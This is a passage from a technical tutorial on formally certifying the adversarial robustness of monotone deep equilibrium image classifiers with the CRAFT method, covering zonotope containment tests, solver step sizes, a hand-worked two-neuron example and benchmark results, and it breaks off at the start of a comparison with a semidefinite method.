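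The test takes on the order of p²(p + k) operations, or p³ if k is proportional to p, compared with about p⁶ for the linear program in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. If B is a PCA basis with unit-length directions, the inverse of B diag(c) is diag(1/c)Bᵀ, so the certifier doesn't need a general matrix inversion.

### Containments that the test misses

The test is exact if b is zero and the centres coincide. Row i of |A⁻¹A′|1 is then the furthest that the inner shape extends in the i-th direction of A, so if it exceeds 1, some inner point lies outside the outer shape. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* and *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* prove that their linear program is also exact when the outer shape is a parallelotope. The missed containments therefore come from how the test handles the boxes and centres.

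One cause is that the test does not use spare width in the outer box to cover the inner zonotope. In one dimension, an outer shape with A = 1 and b = 1 is the interval [−2, 2], which contains [−1.5, 1.5]. If the inner interval is represented by A′ = 1.5 and b′ = 0, the test computes 1.5 and fails. If it is represented by A′ = 0 and b′ = 1.5, the test computes 0.5 and passes. The result depends on how the inner shape divides its width between the zonotope and the box.

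Another cause is that the test treats the shift between the centres as if each coordinate could move in either direction independently. If the inner shape in the two-dimensional example instead has b′ = (½, ½) and a′ = (1, 1), then d = (1, 1), the second term is (⅓, ½), and the sum is (5/6, 5/4), so the test fails. But the inner shape does fit, because the shift (1, 1) is a third of the outer column (3, 3) and uses none of the other column, which gives a sum of (5/6, ¾).

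A lemma in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* justifies this calculation. It shows that an inner zonotope with a shifted centre fits into a symmetric outer shape exactly when it still fits after moving to the outer centre and gaining the shift as an extra column. Applied to CH-Zonotopes, this gives the alternative test

|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹(a′ − a)| + |A⁻¹ diag(max(0, b′ − b))|1 ≤ 1.

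This test is better for shifts along a long direction of a thin shape, but it cannot use spare width in the outer box to cover the shift. Both tests are sound, so a certifier can run both and accept if either succeeds.

If the box errors are treated as ordinary columns, the linear program is at least as precise as the fast test of Müller and colleagues, because the proof of that test supplies a solution to the program. The linear program's own imprecision is usually small. In more than 10,000 random trials with 3 to 10 dimensions, *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* found a loss below 1 percent in nearly 98 percent of cases and never above 10 percent. In one three-dimensional example, the program failed to detect containment until the inner zonotope was shrunk by less than 1 percent.

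The known worst-case guarantee is much weaker. According to *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, the program's estimate of how much the outer shape must grow is at most √m times the true value, where m is the number of inner error terms. For 40 terms, √m is about 6.3.

In *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff propose a search through the inner shape's corners and two randomised methods that confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability. A certifier could use the randomised methods only to decide when a slower exact check is worthwhile.

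A rounding error could make a result unsound if the computed sum is just below 1 and the true sum just above, whereas a missed containment could not. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) reduces safety claims about control systems to containment questions in a formal logic, and a numerical solver supplies a witness of containment. For CH-Zonotopes, the matrix A⁻¹A′ could be part of such a witness, and a separate checker could verify the inequality in exact arithmetic.

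### Precision and speed in experiments

To measure how much precision the fast test loses, Müller and colleagues compared it with the linear program on a digit classifier with 40 hidden neurons. For each of 100 images, they ran the certifier with forward-backward splitting until the fast test succeeded. They then searched for the largest factor by which they could scale the inner shape while the linear program still proved containment. By this measure, the fast test was 1.8 percent less precise on average. It was more than 10,000 times faster. A single linear-program check took over 500 seconds on average and up to 2,000 seconds, and certifying one image can require hundreds of checks.

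The comparison included only pairs of shapes that the fast test had already accepted, so it doesn't show how often the linear program would have found containment earlier, or found it on images where the fast test never succeeds. The result also comes from a single small network, because the linear program is impractical for larger ones.

A separate experiment measured the precision lost in consolidation. Computing the exact volume of a zonotope takes exponential time, so Müller and colleagues trained monDEQs with only 2, 3 and 4 hidden neurons, on artificial data with five input features and three classes. They ran 250 abstract iterations, averaged over the last 50 and took the median over 100 inputs. A single consolidation increased the volume by a factor that grew with the dimension. After five more solver steps, the ratio of the volume to its value before the consolidation was close to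 1. This ratio rose slightly with dimension for forward-backward splitting but showed no such trend for Peaceman-Rachford splitting, even though Peaceman-Rachford's auxiliary variables make each consolidation less precise.

A ratio near 1 means the solver's contraction offsets the growth from consolidation, so the shapes don't keep expanding. But a loose enclosure that has stopped changing also has a ratio of 1, so this experiment provides little evidence of how tight the shapes are.

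The comparison with ordinary zonotopes is more informative on that point, and it includes a convolutional network with 800 hidden neurons for CIFAR-10. Müller and colleagues first ran the certifier and recorded every solver step. They then repeated the same steps with zonotopes, without consolidation or containment checks. The second run proves nothing because it never establishes containment, but it shows what bounds the solver steps would give if A could grow freely.

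The two sets of bounds were practically identical for properties that the certifier failed to prove. They differed much more for proved properties, because the certifier stops as soon as it succeeds, before further steps can offset the loss from consolidation. The ordinary zonotopes never met a postcondition that the CH-Zonotopes missed. On the 40-neuron network, consolidation also reduced the average running time almost fivefold, even though the run with ordinary zonotopes skipped the containment checks.

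Müller and colleagues also tested what each part of the shape contributes, using 100 digit images, an 87-neuron classifier and perturbations of up to 0.05 per pixel:

| Shape | Images with containment | Images certified | Average seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope and box | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Box only | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Zonotope only, with consolidation | 100 | 30 | 23.2 |

The zonotope part is essential for precision, since boxes alone reached containment on every image but were too loose to certify any. The box part did not increase the number of certificates, but it made the analysis faster and much less sensitive to the solver's step size α. Without the box part, Müller and colleagues found no α for which forward-backward splitting reached containment on this network.

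## Running the certifier and diagnosing failures

Müller and colleagues' certifier, CRAFT (Convex Relaxation Abstract Fixpoint iTeration), combines the containment test, the tightening steps and the CH-Zonotope in one loop. *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Müller, Staab and colleagues, 2021) described a first version, and their 2023 paper changed some details.

### The loop, line by line

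For an image x, a radius ε and the correct class t, a slightly simplified CRAFT runs as follows:

```
 1  craft(x, eps, t):
 2      X = box of radius eps around x
 3      S = the single state z = z*(x), u = z*(x)
 4      contained = false
 5      for n = 1 to 500:
 6          if not contained:
 7              outer = expand(consolidate(S))
 8              S = PR(X, outer)
 9              contained = (S lies inside outer)
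10          else:
11              S = FB(X, S)              # z only; u is dropped
12          if contained and class t wins everywhere in S:
13              return "certified"
14      return "not certified"
```

**Line 3** runs the ordinary solver once on the unperturbed image and starts the analysis at the fixpoint it finds. Any starting point is sound for Peaceman-Rachford splitting (PR), but this one saves steps because the fixpoints for slightly altered images usually lie nearby.

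**Lines 7 and 8** reduce the shape to a proper CH-Zonotope, enlarge it slightly and take one abstract PR step. The shape must cover both z and the auxiliary variable u, so for 87 neurons it has 174 dimensions. PR begins each step by computing 2z − u. For a neuron with a positive state, z and u are equal once the solver has settled, so 2z − u equals z. If z and u each have an interval of radius r and share error terms, the terms partly cancel and the result also has radius r. If the certifier consolidates z and u separately, it loses the link between them and the radius becomes 3r. In the first version of CRAFT, Müller and colleagues found that separate consolidation prevented containment.

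**Line 9** applies the fast containment test, with the consolidated and expanded shape as the outer one.

**Line 11** tightens the enclosure with forward-backward splitting (FB).

**Line 12** subtracts the scores before bounding them. Let d be the difference between the output weights of class t and those of a rival class, and δ the difference between their constants. Over a CH-Zonotope with matrix A, box b and centre a, the smallest possible lead of class t is

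d·a + δ − Σₖ|(dA)ₖ| − Σᵢ|dᵢ|bᵢ.

CRAFT succeeds if this number is positive for every rival. The test is valid only after containment, because earlier shapes may omit fixpoints. After containment, a certifier could also prove the lead over different rivals on different shapes, since each of these shapes contains every fixpoint.

CRAFT's soundness (Theorem 5.2) follows from the earlier results. Consolidation and expansion only enlarge a shape, so a sound solver step remains sound when they are added. Containment therefore still proves that S contains all the fixpoints, and tightening S keeps them inside it. Because the output layer is affine, the certifier can compute the smallest lead over the shape exactly. If that lead is positive, the certificate covers every input in the ball.

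### Peaceman-Rachford until containment

Müller and colleagues use PR to find containment because it contracts faster than FB and is much less sensitive to its step size. Winston and Kolter had already observed that PR typically needs fewer iterations on individual inputs. The 87-neuron digit classifier from earlier sections has a margin m of 20 and an FB limit of 0.0125, so L is about 57. Borisevich's convergence rates imply that the error for this classifier halves within 11 FB steps or 4 PR steps at the step sizes those rates assume.

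*Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) reports the same ordering for a recurrent network with a related convergence guarantee. In that network, one PR step multiplies the error by an estimated 0.964 or 0.481, depending on how strongly the weights are constrained.

These rates describe single states, but a shape shrinks only if the contraction outweighs the error that ReLU adds. FB contracts states slowly when its step size is within the proved limit, which may be why FB alone reached containment on this network only with larger steps.

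### Why the step size of Peaceman-Rachford must stay fixed

Setting the old and new states equal in the PR update gives the value at which u settles:

u* = (1 − α)z* + α(Wz* + Ux + b).

For a neuron with a positive state, α cancels, but for a neuron at zero, u* generally changes with α, as noted earlier.

A single neuron that computes ReLU(−1) shows what can go wrong. Its fixpoint is z = 0, and with α = 1 the auxiliary variable settles at u = −1. Suppose the certifier has enclosed exactly this state and now takes a step with α = 0.1:

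1. 2z − u = 1.
2. Solving the linear part gives (1 − 0.1)/1.1 ≈ 0.818.
3. The new u is 2 × 0.818 − 1 ≈ 0.636, and z = ReLU(u) is also 0.636.

The new shape no longer contains the fixpoint 0, although every calculation in the step was correct, because the old enclosure of u was not valid for the new α. All PR steps between the outer and inner shapes of a containment test must therefore use the same α, and so must any PR steps that tighten the result.

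A certifier that finds containment with FB cannot simply switch to PR, because it has no enclosure of u. In principle, it could compute one by applying the formula for u* to its enclosure of z* and the input box.

### Forward-backward steps with a searched step size

The result that FB steps preserve the fixpoints of ReLU networks at any α from 0 to 1 is Theorem 5.1, and its proof is short. Let z* be the fixpoint for x, and let y = Wz* + Ux + b, so that z* = ReLU(y). One FB step turns z* into

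ReLU((1 − α)z* + αy).

If a coordinate of y is positive, the same coordinate of z* equals it, so their weighted average is also that number and ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the coordinate of y is zero or negative, the same coordinate of z* is 0. The average is then α times the coordinate of y, which is not positive, so ReLU returns 0. The step therefore maps z* to itself, and a sound abstract step keeps z* in the shape. This argument requires only α ≥ 0, so it also holds when α is greater than 1.

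CRAFT uses a line search to find the α that is best for proving the property, even if it is far above the solver's convergence limit. Müller and colleagues found that the best α depends heavily on the image and on the step size of the PR phase, so a fixed value would be a poor substitute for the search.

Their proof relies on ReLU, so for other activations they restrict tightening to step sizes at which the solver provably converges. This restriction is stronger than necessary if the implementation uses the proximal operator described earlier, because a state z is then a fixpoint of the FB step exactly when −((I − W)z − (Ux + b)) is a subgradient of the penalty h at z, which does not depend on the step size α.

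Neither solver is always better for tightening. PR contracts more strongly, and on some problems this gives tighter shapes than FB with a searched step size. The 2021 version took 20 further PR steps after containment before switching to FB, because PR was more stable.

The containment proof does not allow the state to share error terms with the input. After containment, the shape only has to cover each input together with its own fixpoint, so the two can share error terms again. These terms can cancel, which helps tightening. Consolidation removes the sharing, which is a reason to consolidate rarely during tightening.

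### Expansion

The last step before each abstract PR step is expansion. CRAFT replaces the vector of consolidation coefficients c by

(1 + w_mul)c + w_add·1,

where w_mul and w_add are small non-negative numbers. It sets both to zero once it has found containment.

The one-number network f(x, z) = ReLU(z/2 + x), with x between 0.9 and 1.1, shows why expansion helps. If the analysis starts at the central fixpoint 2, every shape is an interval from 2 − r to 2 + r, and each step changes r to r/2 + 0.1. Without expansion, containment never happens, as an earlier section showed. Adding 0.01 to r before every step gives containment at the fifth step, which maps the interval from 1.793 to 2.207 into the one from 1.797 to 2.203. Adding 0.1 instead gives containment at the second step, but with a looser result, 1.775 to 2.225. Further steps would tighten either enclosure towards the exact range, 1.8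 to 2.2.

Numerical analysts call this device epsilon-inflation and have used it for decades. *Sensitivity Analysis Using a Fixed Point Interval Iteration* (Goldsztejn, 2008) starts from one approximate solution and encloses the solutions of equations with uncertain parameters. Without inflation, the boxes converge to a limit that contains all the solutions, but no box falls strictly inside its predecessor, so the proof never completes. A test problem with two equations and three uncertain parameters took four iterations with inflation. *Self-Similar Singular Solutions to the Nonlinear Schrödinger and the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equations* (2024) uses a similar loop in a computer-assisted proof about differential equations. The loop starts at a point, enlarges each new set by a small factor, and reports failure after 10 steps or as soon as a bound is no longer finite.

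The additive part matters more than the multiplicative one. Rump (1998), in *A Note on Epsilon-Inflation*, shows that purely multiplicative inflation can fail however strongly the step contracts. In a version of his example, a step sends the point (h, v) to (v, h/4). A box with half-widths 2 and 0.25 becomes one with half-widths 0.25 and 0.5, which is too tall to fit inside the first. The next box has half-widths 0.5 and 0.0625, which is too wide to fit inside the second. Multiplying both half-widths by a common factor before each step does not change these proportions, so no box fits inside the one before it. Rump's iteration stopped after 5 steps with an additive constant equal to a tenth or a fifth of the first iterate's width. CRAFT's comparison with older shapes would also work here, because each box is a quarter the size of the one from two steps earlier.

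Rump gives exact conditions for strict containment when each step is affine, multiplying the state by a matrix C and adding a fixed interval. With purely additive inflation, box analysis reaches strict containment if and only if |C|, the matrix of absolute values, meets the spectral-radius condition from the comparison of domains. If the analysis computes exact images of sets instead of boxes, C itself must meet the condition. The rotating matrix U from that comparison meets only the second condition, so additive inflation can achieve strict containment with exact images but never with boxes. Too much multiplicative inflation can prevent containment even when these conditions hold, because it can cancel the contraction. In a network, large shapes also make more neurons' ranges cross zero, and each of these neurons adds error.

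Expansion resembles widening, and the 2021 version of CRAFT called it that, but the two have different purposes. Widening ensures that a sequence of joined shapes eventually stops growing. CRAFT does not join its shapes. Expansion makes each outer shape a little larger so that the next one is more likely to fit inside it, but does not guarantee that one ever will.

### Optimising the ReLU slopes

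The DeepZ rule for ReLU uses the slope λ that minimises the error at each neuron. Any other slope between 0 and 1 is also sound with a suitable offset, and may work better for proving the property. If a neuron's input y ranges from −2 to 2, the standard slope of ½ permits outputs down to −1. A slope of 0 gives the range 0 to 2, which helps if the proof depends on the neuron's lowest output, but no longer tracks how the output depends on y.

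When an image is close to being certified, CRAFT unrolls some solver steps from an enclosure that already contains the fixpoints. The unrolled steps form an ordinary layered network, so gradient descent can adjust each slope to increase the smallest lead of class t. In the 2023 paper, the full setting unrolls 40 solver steps and takes 200 gradient steps, while the reduced setting unrolls 20 and takes 60. In the 2021 version, the reduced optimisation ran if the smallest lead was above −1, and a longer one ran if it was above −0.15.

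### Working settings

The implementation consolidates every third or fifth step, rather than at every step as in the pseudocode, and keeps the 10 most recent consolidated states. It compares each new shape with all of them, so the outer shape may be up to 30 or 50 steps old. It recomputes the principal component basis only every 30 steps. Successive solver steps stretch the shape in similar directions, so an older basis still fits reasonably well.

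Müller and colleagues used these settings for their image classifiers, all trained with m = 20:

| Network | Consolidation before containment | α for PR | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 or 87 neurons | every 3 steps | 0.1 | constant |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | every 5 steps | 0.06 | constant |
| MNIST, 200 neurons | every 5 steps | 0.05 | constant |
| MNIST, convolutional, 648 neurons | every 5 steps | 0.05 | none |
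| CIFAR-10, 200 neurons or convolutional with 800 | every 3 steps | 0.06 | growing |

Constant expansion keeps w_mul at 0.001 and w_add at 0.01. Growing expansion starts at the same values, then multiplies w_mul by 1.1 and w_add by 1.2 every second iteration. After 50 iterations, w_add is about 0.95, so a run that has not reached containment by then uses much larger shapes.

After containment, the implementation consolidates every 50 steps for MNIST and every 30 for CIFAR-10. It stops after 500 steps in total, or earlier if the shape reaches a width of 10⁹ in any direction before containment or the lead does not improve for three consolidation periods after containment. These limits affect running time and the number of certificates, but not soundness.

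Müller and colleagues needed only a coarse manual search to find these values, and they report that results were stable for most of them. The values are a reasonable starting point for a new monDEQ, but the step sizes may need adjusting if its m or L is very different.

### What each component contributes

Müller and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by removing components one at a time, testing on the 87-neuron MNIST network with 100 images and ε = 0.05. Attacks failed on 75 of the images, so no sound certifier could have certified more than 75.

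| Variant | Images with containment | Images certified | Average seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRAFT | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Box only | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No expansion | 50 | 9 | 18.9 |
| Final shape must lie inside its predecessor | 100 | 0 | 7.1 |
| PR only | 100 | 27 | 4.1 |
| FB only | 100 | 26, without a formal guarantee | 8.0 |
| No slope optimisation | 100 | 24 | 7.8 |
| Reduced slope optimisation | 100 | 27 | 13.9 |

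CRAFT needs both the zonotope part and free tightening to certify anything here. Expansion is the next most important component, but half of the images still reached containment without it, probably because consolidation also enlarges the shapes. This may be why the convolutional MNIST network reached containment on all 100 images with no expansion.

The choice of solver and the slope optimisation make smaller differences. PR alone gave 90 percent of the certificates in less than a quarter of the time, so it is practical to try it first and run the full procedure only on the remaining images. But a gap of three images is weak evidence that either solver is better. In the 2021 version of this experiment, PR alone certified only 5 images and FB alone 27, so the result depends strongly on the rest of the implementation.

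The 26 certificates from FB alone lack a guarantee because the working step sizes exceed the solver's convergence limit, and CRAFT does not limit its containment check to a single step.

### Diagnosing a failed run

Running an attack on the image is worthwhile before changing any settings, because an adversarial example would rule out a certificate at any setting. If the attack fails, three numbers from each step help locate the problem: the largest width of the shape, the largest row value in the containment test, and the smallest lead of the correct class.

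For containment, the row value must fall to 1 or below. A value that levels off at 1.02 may need only a little more expansion, but one that keeps rising along with the width suggests divergence. After containment, only the best lead found so far matters.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| No containment, and the width levels off | Expansion is missing or purely multiplicative | Add a constant to every coefficient, or increase it gradually |
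| No containment, and the shape alternates between orientations | The solver step rotates the state | Compare with older consolidated shapes, keeping α fixed |
| No containment, although the shapes barely change | The fast test misses a containment | Also run the alternative test for shifted centres |
| The width grows towards 10⁹ | FB is searching for containment, or the step size is unsuitable | Use PR and try several values of α |
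| The width grows even with PR | Separate consolidation of z and u, a domain that is too coarse, or too much expansion | Consolidate z and u jointly, use CH-Zonotopes, and reduce w_mul first |
| The width grows at every setting | The input region is too large for the ReLU approximation | Reduce ε, or split the region if it has few input dimensions |
| Containment, and the lead is still rising at the step limit | Too few tightening steps | Allow more steps and search for a better α in FB |
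| Containment, and the lead stalls just below zero | The ReLU slopes do not suit the property | Optimise the slopes over unrolled steps |
| Containment, and the lead stalls far below zero | The property is false, or the enclosure is too loose | Run a stronger attack, then try a smaller region or another verification method |

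## A two-neuron network certified by hand

Müller and colleagues illustrate their method with a classifier small enough to certify on paper. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and one step of its solver is

s ← ReLU(Ms + Nx),  M = [0.5, −0.1; 0.1, 0.5],  N = [0.1, 0.1; −0.1, 0.1].

The output is y = s₁ − s₂, and the network returns class 1 if y is positive. The input is (0.2, 0.5), and each coordinate may change by up to ε = 0.05. The task is to prove that y is positive for every input in this square.

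### The exact answer

For the central input, Nx = (0.07, 0.03). Starting from zero, the solver produces the iterates (0.07, 0.03), (0.102, 0.052) and (0.1158, 0.0662), which approach the fixpoint (0.1231, 0.0846), where y = 0.0385.

If both neurons are active, meaning that ReLU receives positive numbers, the fixpoint equation is simply s = Ms + Nx. Its solution is

s₁ = (3x₁ + 2x₂)/13,  s₂ = (3x₂ − 2x₁)/13.

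Both values are positive for every input in the square, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and they form a fixpoint of the network. Since the network is a monDEQ, there is no other. The output is therefore

y = (5x₁ − x₂)/13,

which ranges from 0.0154 at the input (0.15, 0.55) to 0.0615 at (0.25, 0.45). The property is true, and it would remain true for any ε below 1/12, or about 0.083. A certifier does not use this formula, but it shows how much each enclosure overestimates.

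### Why boxes fail

We first run the standard analysis with boxes, starting from the state zero. The perturbation makes each coordinate of Nx vary by 0.1 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.01. After one step, s₁ lies between 0.06 and 0.08 and s₂ between 0.02 and 0.04. After two steps, the ranges are 0.086 to 0.118 and 0.036 to 0.068.

Suppose the analyser joins the boxes from this point on. The lower bounds then stay at 0.086 and 0.036, while the upper bounds rise towards 0.1528 and 0.1106. The result for y is

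0.086 − 0.1106 = −0.0246 to 0.1528 − 0.036 = 0.1168,

which includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. The intermediate states are not themselves the problem, because y is positive in every state after the start. The problem is that one box has to enclose the states of many steps, so it pairs a small s₁ from an early step with a large s₂ from a late one. Müller and colleagues ran the standard analysis with zonotopes instead of boxes, and their range for y also includes zero.

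Without joins, a box centred on the central fixpoint keeps its centre. Its radius r (half its width in each coordinate) changes by

r ← 0.6r + 0.01,

because the absolute values in each row of M add up to 0.6. The radius approaches 0.025. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, notes that such box iterations approach the same limit from every starting box if the matrix of absolute values has a spectral radius below 1. Here the spectral radius is 0.6. The limit box gives y between −0.0115 and 0.0885, which is better than the joined result but still not a proof.

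No box can prove this property. Over the true fixpoints, s₁ ranges from 0.1038 to 0.1423 and s₂ from 0.0654 to 0.1038. The smallest s₁ and the largest s₂ are both exactly 1.35/13, so even the tightest box allows y = 0. These two extremes come from different inputs, (0.15, 0.45) and (0.15, 0.55), but a box does not record which values occur together.

### Finding a shape that passes the containment test

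As with the one-number network, a run that starts from the central fixpoint alone never reaches containment. The radii start at 0, 0.01, 0.016 and 0.0196 and keep rising towards 0.025.

For a square of radius r around the central fixpoint, the containment test for CH-Zonotopes becomes

(0.6r + 0.01)/r ≤ 1

in both rows. A square of radius 0.02 gives 0.022/0.02 = 1.1 and fails. A square of radius 0.03 gives 0.028/0.03 = 0.933 and passes, which proves that the next shape contains every fixpoint. Both coordinates stay above 0.056 in that shape, so ReLU adds no error.

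CRAFT would find a suitable square by expansion. With its constant settings and directions parallel to the axes, the first outer square has radius 0.01, and the test gives 1.6. The next has radius 1.001 · 0.016 + 0.01 = 0.026, and the test gives 0.984.

Any positive additive margin would eventually work in this example. Mayer (1998), in *Epsilon-inflation with contractive interval functions*, proves that adding a fixed margin leads to containment after finitely many steps if the interval step is a contraction. Here, one step reduces the distance between two boxes to at most 0.6 times its previous value. With a margin δ, the outer radius approaches 0.025 + 2.5δ, which is above the threshold of 0.025.

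### Tightening the shape into a proof

The shape that passes the test is a zonotope. If s* is the central fixpoint, its points are

s* + 0.03·Mv + 0.05·Ne,

where the two entries of v come from the starting square, the two entries of e come from the input, and all four range over [−1, 1]. To bound y, subtract the second row of each matrix from the first. This gives (0.4, −0.6) for M and (0.2, 0) for N, so y can differ from 0.0385 by at most

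0.03·(0.4 + 0.6) + 0.05·0.2 = 0.04.

The range is −0.0015 to 0.0785, which just misses a proof.

One tightening step multiplies the existing error terms by M and adds the input's contribution again. The row for the starting square becomes (0.14, −0.34), and the row for the input becomes (0.3, −0.02). The largest possible deviation is now

0.03·0.48 + 0.05·0.32 = 0.0304,

so y is at least 0.0081. This completes the certificate. Further steps are unnecessary, but they show where the enclosure is heading:

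| Shape | Deviation of y due to the starting square | Deviation of y due to the input | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| At containment | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | −0.0015 to 0.0785 |
| After one tightening step | 0.0144 | 0.0160 | 0.0081 to 0.0689 |
| After two tightening steps | 0.0066 | 0.0194 | 0.0125 to 0.0645 |
| Exact fixpoints | 0 | 0.0231 | 0.0154 to 0.0615 |

The starting square was arbitrary, and the solver's contraction gradually removes its influence. Sharing error terms between the state and the input makes no difference in these steps, because each input coordinate always moves y in the same direction, so nothing can cancel.

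### The same proof with a tilted square

A shape with only two error terms can also prove the property if it points in the right directions. Let t = s₁ + s₂. While both neurons are active, a solver step is

y ← 0.5y − 0.1t + 0.2x₁,  t ← 0.1y + 0.5t + 0.2x₂.

The intervals for y and t again have radius r, which each step updates to 0.6r + 0.01. Starting from r = 0.03, one step gives r = 0.028, so the new intervals lie inside the old ones, with y between 0.0105 and 0.0665. This completes the proof without any tightening.

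In the (s₁, s₂) plane, this shape is a square standing on one corner. It shrinks no faster than the upright square, but one of its directions is y. In the upright square, the uncertainty of y is the sum of two radii.

Consolidation has to choose such directions automatically. For the zonotope at containment, AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so principal component analysis does not single out any perpendicular pair of directions. If the program happened to choose the axes and consolidated after every step, the shapes would all be upright squares and the proof would never succeed. Tightening for several steps without consolidation avoids this.

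As long as both neurons stay active, each enclosure's lower bound on y falls linearly as ε grows, so we can easily calculate the largest perturbation each could certify. For the zonotope, the starting square has radius 0.6ε, as above.

| Enclosure | Range of y at ε = 0.05 | Certifies ε up to about |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes joined from the second step | −0.0246 to 0.1168 | 0.020 |
| Boxes without joins, in the limit | −0.0115 to 0.0885 | 0.038 |
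| Tightest box around the fixpoints | 0 to 0.0769 | 0.050 |
| Zonotope after two tightening steps | 0.0125 to 0.0645 | 0.074 |
| Tilted square, in the limit | 0.0135 to 0.0635 | 0.077 |
| Exact fixpoints | 0.0154 to 0.0615 | 0.083 |

### Checking the solver's step size

The update is a forward-backward step with α = 0.1 for the weights W = [−4, −1; 1, −4]. Here I − W = [5, 1; −1, 5], so L² = 26. Müller and colleagues constructed W with m = 4, so Winston and Kolter's convergence limit is 8/26 (about 0.308) rather than the printed 0.1538, as noted earlier. The step size of 0.1 is below both values.

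The true margin is 5 rather than 4, because the term PᵀP adds 1. With m = 5, the limit is 10/26, or about 0.385, and the guaranteed contraction factor for α = 0.1 is √(1 − 1 + 0.26), or about 0.51. M shrinks every distance by exactly this factor while both neurons are active.

A different step size would not have made the box analysis succeed. For any α up to 0.2, the boxes' limit radius is 0.025, because the input's contribution and the amount of shrinkage are both proportional to α. Above 0.2 the limit radius grows, and from α = 1/3 the boxes diverge, although the solver itself converges for α up to 0.385.

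### What changes with hundreds of neurons

The proof has the same structure in a large network, but the example is unusually easy in two respects.

One is that its solver converges quickly and hardly rotates the state. If a step shrinks the plane by a factor ρ and turns it by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, a result of Xie and Alanwar implies that the box radius changes by a factor of ρ(cos θ + sin θ), ignoring what new inputs add. Here ρ is 0.51 and θ is about 11 degrees, so the radius changes by a factor of 0.6. For the 87-neuron digit classifier, the best guaranteed ρ for forward-backward splitting is about 0.935. At that rate, a rotation of just over 4 degrees per step would make boxes in a plane grow. On a 40-neuron classifier, Müller and colleagues found that boxes did diverge quickly with forward-backward splitting.

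The more important difference is that both neurons stay active throughout the example. In a large network, some neurons are usually uncertain, meaning that their input ranges cross zero, and ReLU adds error at each of them. Neurons that are always off add no error. According to *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026), they can make up more than half of the neurons in modern vision networks, and a verifier can remove them from the problem.

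If no neuron is uncertain, the shortcut from the exact calculation works for a network of any size. We solve one linear system and check the signs over the whole ball. If some neurons are uncertain, each combination of on and off may have a different linear system. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives the worst case as 2ᵁ combinations for U uncertain ReLU neurons.

When the input of the two-neuron network moves to (0.5, 0.35), with ε still 0.05, the formula for s₂ is now positive only where 3x₂ > 2x₁. In the rest of the square, s₂ is zero and s₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/5. Over both cases, the exact range of y is 0.1423 to 0.1833.

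A starting square of radius 0.03 around the new central fixpoint still passes the containment test with 0.933. But the value entering the second ReLU ranges from −0.0242 to 0.0318, so the zonotope rule multiplies the existing errors in s₂ by 0.57 and adds a new one of size 0.0069. After two tightening steps, the zonotope gives y between 0.1307 and 0.1885. This easily proves that y is positive, but the range is 41 percent wider than the exact one, compared with 13 percent for the original input. More steps would remove almost all of the excess for the original input, but some of it is permanent here because every step adds a new ReLU error.

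## What has been certified and what a certificate leaves open

Only experiments can show how much CRAFT can prove about trained networks. Müller and colleagues ran it on seven monDEQ image classifiers with 40 to 800 hidden neurons and on a network that outputs recommendations for avoiding another aircraft.

### Seven image classifiers

They used the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a single Nvidia TITAN RTX graphics card. They trained the networks in the ordinary way, without a penalty that makes proofs easier. They also attacked the images, following the gradient for 50 steps towards each wrong class and restarting 20 times. As before, the number of images that survive the attack is an upper limit on the number of certificates.

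| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Correct | Survive attack | Certified | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 34 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 15.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 96 | 73 | 24 | 49 | 13.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 54 | 14.0 |
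| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 14 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 3 | 41.1 |

The times are averages over correctly classified images. In the undecided cases, either CRAFT's enclosure was too loose for a proof, or the attack missed an adversarial example.

The number of certified images is a poor way to rank networks by robustness. Among the fully connected MNIST networks, the one with 200 neurons survives more attacks than the one with 40, but CRAFT certifies fewer of its images. The wider network may well be more robust and merely harder to analyse. But size alone does not explain the difficulty, because the two convolutional networks are the largest and also the easiest to certify. For these, CRAFT certified 85 percent of the images that survived attack on MNIST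 and 91 percent on CIFAR-10. Müller and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

The perturbation for CIFAR-10 is 2/255, less than a sixth of the one for MNIST, and the convolutional network misclassifies 45 of the 100 unperturbed images. Its certified accuracy is 29 percent, even though only three images remain undecided.

If we treat the 100 images as a random sample of the test set, 36 certificates are compatible with a certified accuracy of roughly 27 to 46 percent on the whole set.

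The upper limit depends on the strength of the attack. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found that standard attacks can overstate the robustness of general equilibrium networks. These attacks take the gradient at the final state and ignore the solver's intermediate states, so they can miss useful directions. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* shows that the gradient computation of monDEQs also provably converges, so the problem may be milder for them. A stronger attack would only move images from "undecided" to "not robust" and would not affect the certified ones.

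### Comparison with the semidefinite method

Müller and colleagues also compared CRAFT with SemiSDP, the most precise of three earlier methods by Chen and colleagues. SemiSDP bounds the differences between class scores with a convex optimisation solver, which limits it to 87 hidden neurons, so the comparison covers only the two smallest MNIST networks. The last column below is SemiSDP's average time divided by CRAFT's.

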